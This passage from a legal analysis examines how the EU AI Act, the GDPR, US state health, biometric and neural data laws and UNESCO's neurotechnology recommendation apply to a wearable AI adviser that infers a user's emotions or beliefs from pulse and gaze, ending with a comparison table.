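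Emotion recognition systems that aren't banned are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that uses heart rate or voice to monitor its wearer's emotions and suggest improvements, which is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. This example is close to a personal adviser, but the guidelines aren't final. The consultation on them ran until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as a personal adviser does.

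High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the "Digital Omnibus on AI" postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can sell a mood-reading watch without meeting these requirements, though the bans and the notice rules already apply.

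The ban on emotion recognition and the high-risk rules do not cover inferences from words alone. EUobserver criticises this gap because so many people use chatbots for emotional support. Amazon's Bee wristband apparently used only words to make an inference about Eadicicco. If it had used her tone of voice, the Act's rules on emotion recognition could have applied.

### Heart rate and beliefs under the GDPR

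A company has to comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act. A practice that the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

The GDPR forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. Biometric data counts as one of these categories only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. The guest's adviser uses her pulse to advise her rather than to identify her, so it doesn't belong in that category.

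It may still be health data, which is another special category. The GDPR defines health data as personal data about physical or mental health that reveals information about a person's health status. In 2015, under an earlier law, the EU's data protection authorities advised that raw sensor readings are health data if someone can use them, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health. One pulse reading from a dinner reveals very little, but a year of heart rate and sleep data can reveal a lot. An adviser that builds a lasting user model should therefore treat such a record as health data.

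The special categories also include data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and the Court of Justice has interpreted "reveals" broadly. In case C-184/20, the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania refused to file a declaration of interests, parts of which the national ethics commission would have published online. Such declarations named the filer's spouse or partner, and readers could infer the filer's sexual orientation from that name. The court ruled in 2022 that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, even though the declaration didn't mention sexual orientation.

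The court later went further in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company wanted to obtain it. In 2024 it also treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although customers might have been buying them for someone else. An adviser's note that its user is Catholic would therefore be sensitive even if the note were wrong.

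It is less clear how these rulings apply to the data behind such a note. A partner's name indicates someone's sexual orientation fairly directly, whereas a pulse reading is very weak evidence of a belief, if it is evidence at all. If every weak clue counted as sensitive, almost any long record of behaviour would too. The case for protection is therefore strongest for the adviser's conclusion, although the readings may be protected separately as health data.

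The GDPR lets a company process sensitive data if the user explicitly consents for a specific purpose, and the user can withdraw that consent later. The GDPR may therefore permit an inference that the AI Act forbids. The guest can also ask the company for a copy of the personal data in her user model and have inaccurate data corrected. But she can't consent on her host's behalf to the adviser recording his voice or drawing conclusions about him.

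The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would clarify that information isn't personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person. Another would give AI developers an exception for sensitive data that remains in their systems despite efforts to keep it out. That exception would be of little use to an adviser that infers beliefs on purpose. A leaked draft would have protected only data that reveals sensitive facts directly, reversing much of the ruling in C-184/20, but the Commission dropped this before publishing its proposal. The regulation of July 2026 amended the AI Act but did not change the GDPR, so the existing definitions apply unless the Parliament and Council adopt the separate proposal.

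### A patchwork of American laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that sells smartwatches directly to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but most of the more specific rules come from the states.

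Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers much of what a personal adviser would collect. Its definition of health data includes vital signs, bodily functions and health information a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect this data unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation. The law doesn't protect beliefs as such, but if the adviser collected the guest's pulse to track her fitness and later used it to infer her religion, it would probably need new consent.

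Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is stricter but covers fewer kinds of data. It applies to fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, scans of the hand or face, and information based on these that identifies someone. Companies need a written release, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The list doesn't include pulse, and recording where someone looks isn't the same as scanning their iris. The law might help the guest's host more than the guest, because the company would need a release from him if her glasses made a voiceprint to recognise him.

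Four states have also passed laws on neural data, meaning information from measurements of the nervous system.

| State | In force since | Part of the nervous system | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Covers data used, or intended for use, to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
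| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | Leaves out the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord |

An EEG headband measures the brain directly, so all four laws could apply to it, although Colorado's requires a link to identification. The case for covering a watch is weaker because it measures blood flow, from which nerve activity can only be inferred. Skin conductance is harder to classify because nerves directly control the sweat glands. Lawmakers in other states, including Minnesota and Massachusetts, have introduced similar bills.

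California's general privacy law may affect an adviser more than the state's rule on neural data does. It treats inferences about a person's preferences, attitudes and psychological trends as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. If the law covers an adviser, users can therefore ask to see the inferences the adviser has made about them. The law also treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive, and lets users limit some uses of information about them.

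In the US Senate, the proposed MIND Act would require the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and recommend rules. The bill, introduced in September 2025, also covers data such as heart rate variability and eye tracking when someone could use it to infer a mental state. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and it would give users no new rights even if it became law.

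### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for informed consent, transparency and protection of mental privacy, and warns against using neurotechnology to manipulate people. It also covers bodily data that could reveal mental states, so its principles are relevant to an adviser that reads gaze or pulse. The recommendation isn't binding, but governments can draw on it when writing laws.

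### Four acts under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to an adult who uses an adviser privately and has asked for each function. A question mark shows where the law, or its application to this case, is uncertain.

| Rules | Measuring her pulse | Inferring stress from it | Inferring a belief from it | Using the inference to persuade her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed | **?** Allowed; probably high-risk from December 2027 | **?** May be banned despite her request | **?** Banned if manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm; the inference itself may be banned |
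| GDPR | **?** Needs explicit consent if the record is health data | **?** Probably needs explicit consent | Needs explicit consent | Needs explicit consent to use the belief for this purpose |
| Washington health data law | Needs consent unless necessary for the service she requested | **?** Same rule, if stress reveals her health status | **?** Belief not covered, but a new use of her pulse data probably needs consent | **?** Probably needs consent if it is a new use of her pulse data |
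| Illinois biometric law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| State neural data laws | **?** Probably not covered | **?** Probably not covered, unless the data comes from EEG | **?** Probably not covered, unless the data comes from EEG | **?** Probably not covered, unless the data comes from EEG |
| US federal consumer law | Allowed if the company is honest about it | Allowed if the company is honest about it | Allowed if the company is honest about it | **?** Unlawful if unfair or deceptive |
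| UNESCO recommendation (not binding) | **?** Consent and transparency, if the data could reveal mental states | Consent and transparency | Consent and protection of mental privacy | Advises against manipulation |
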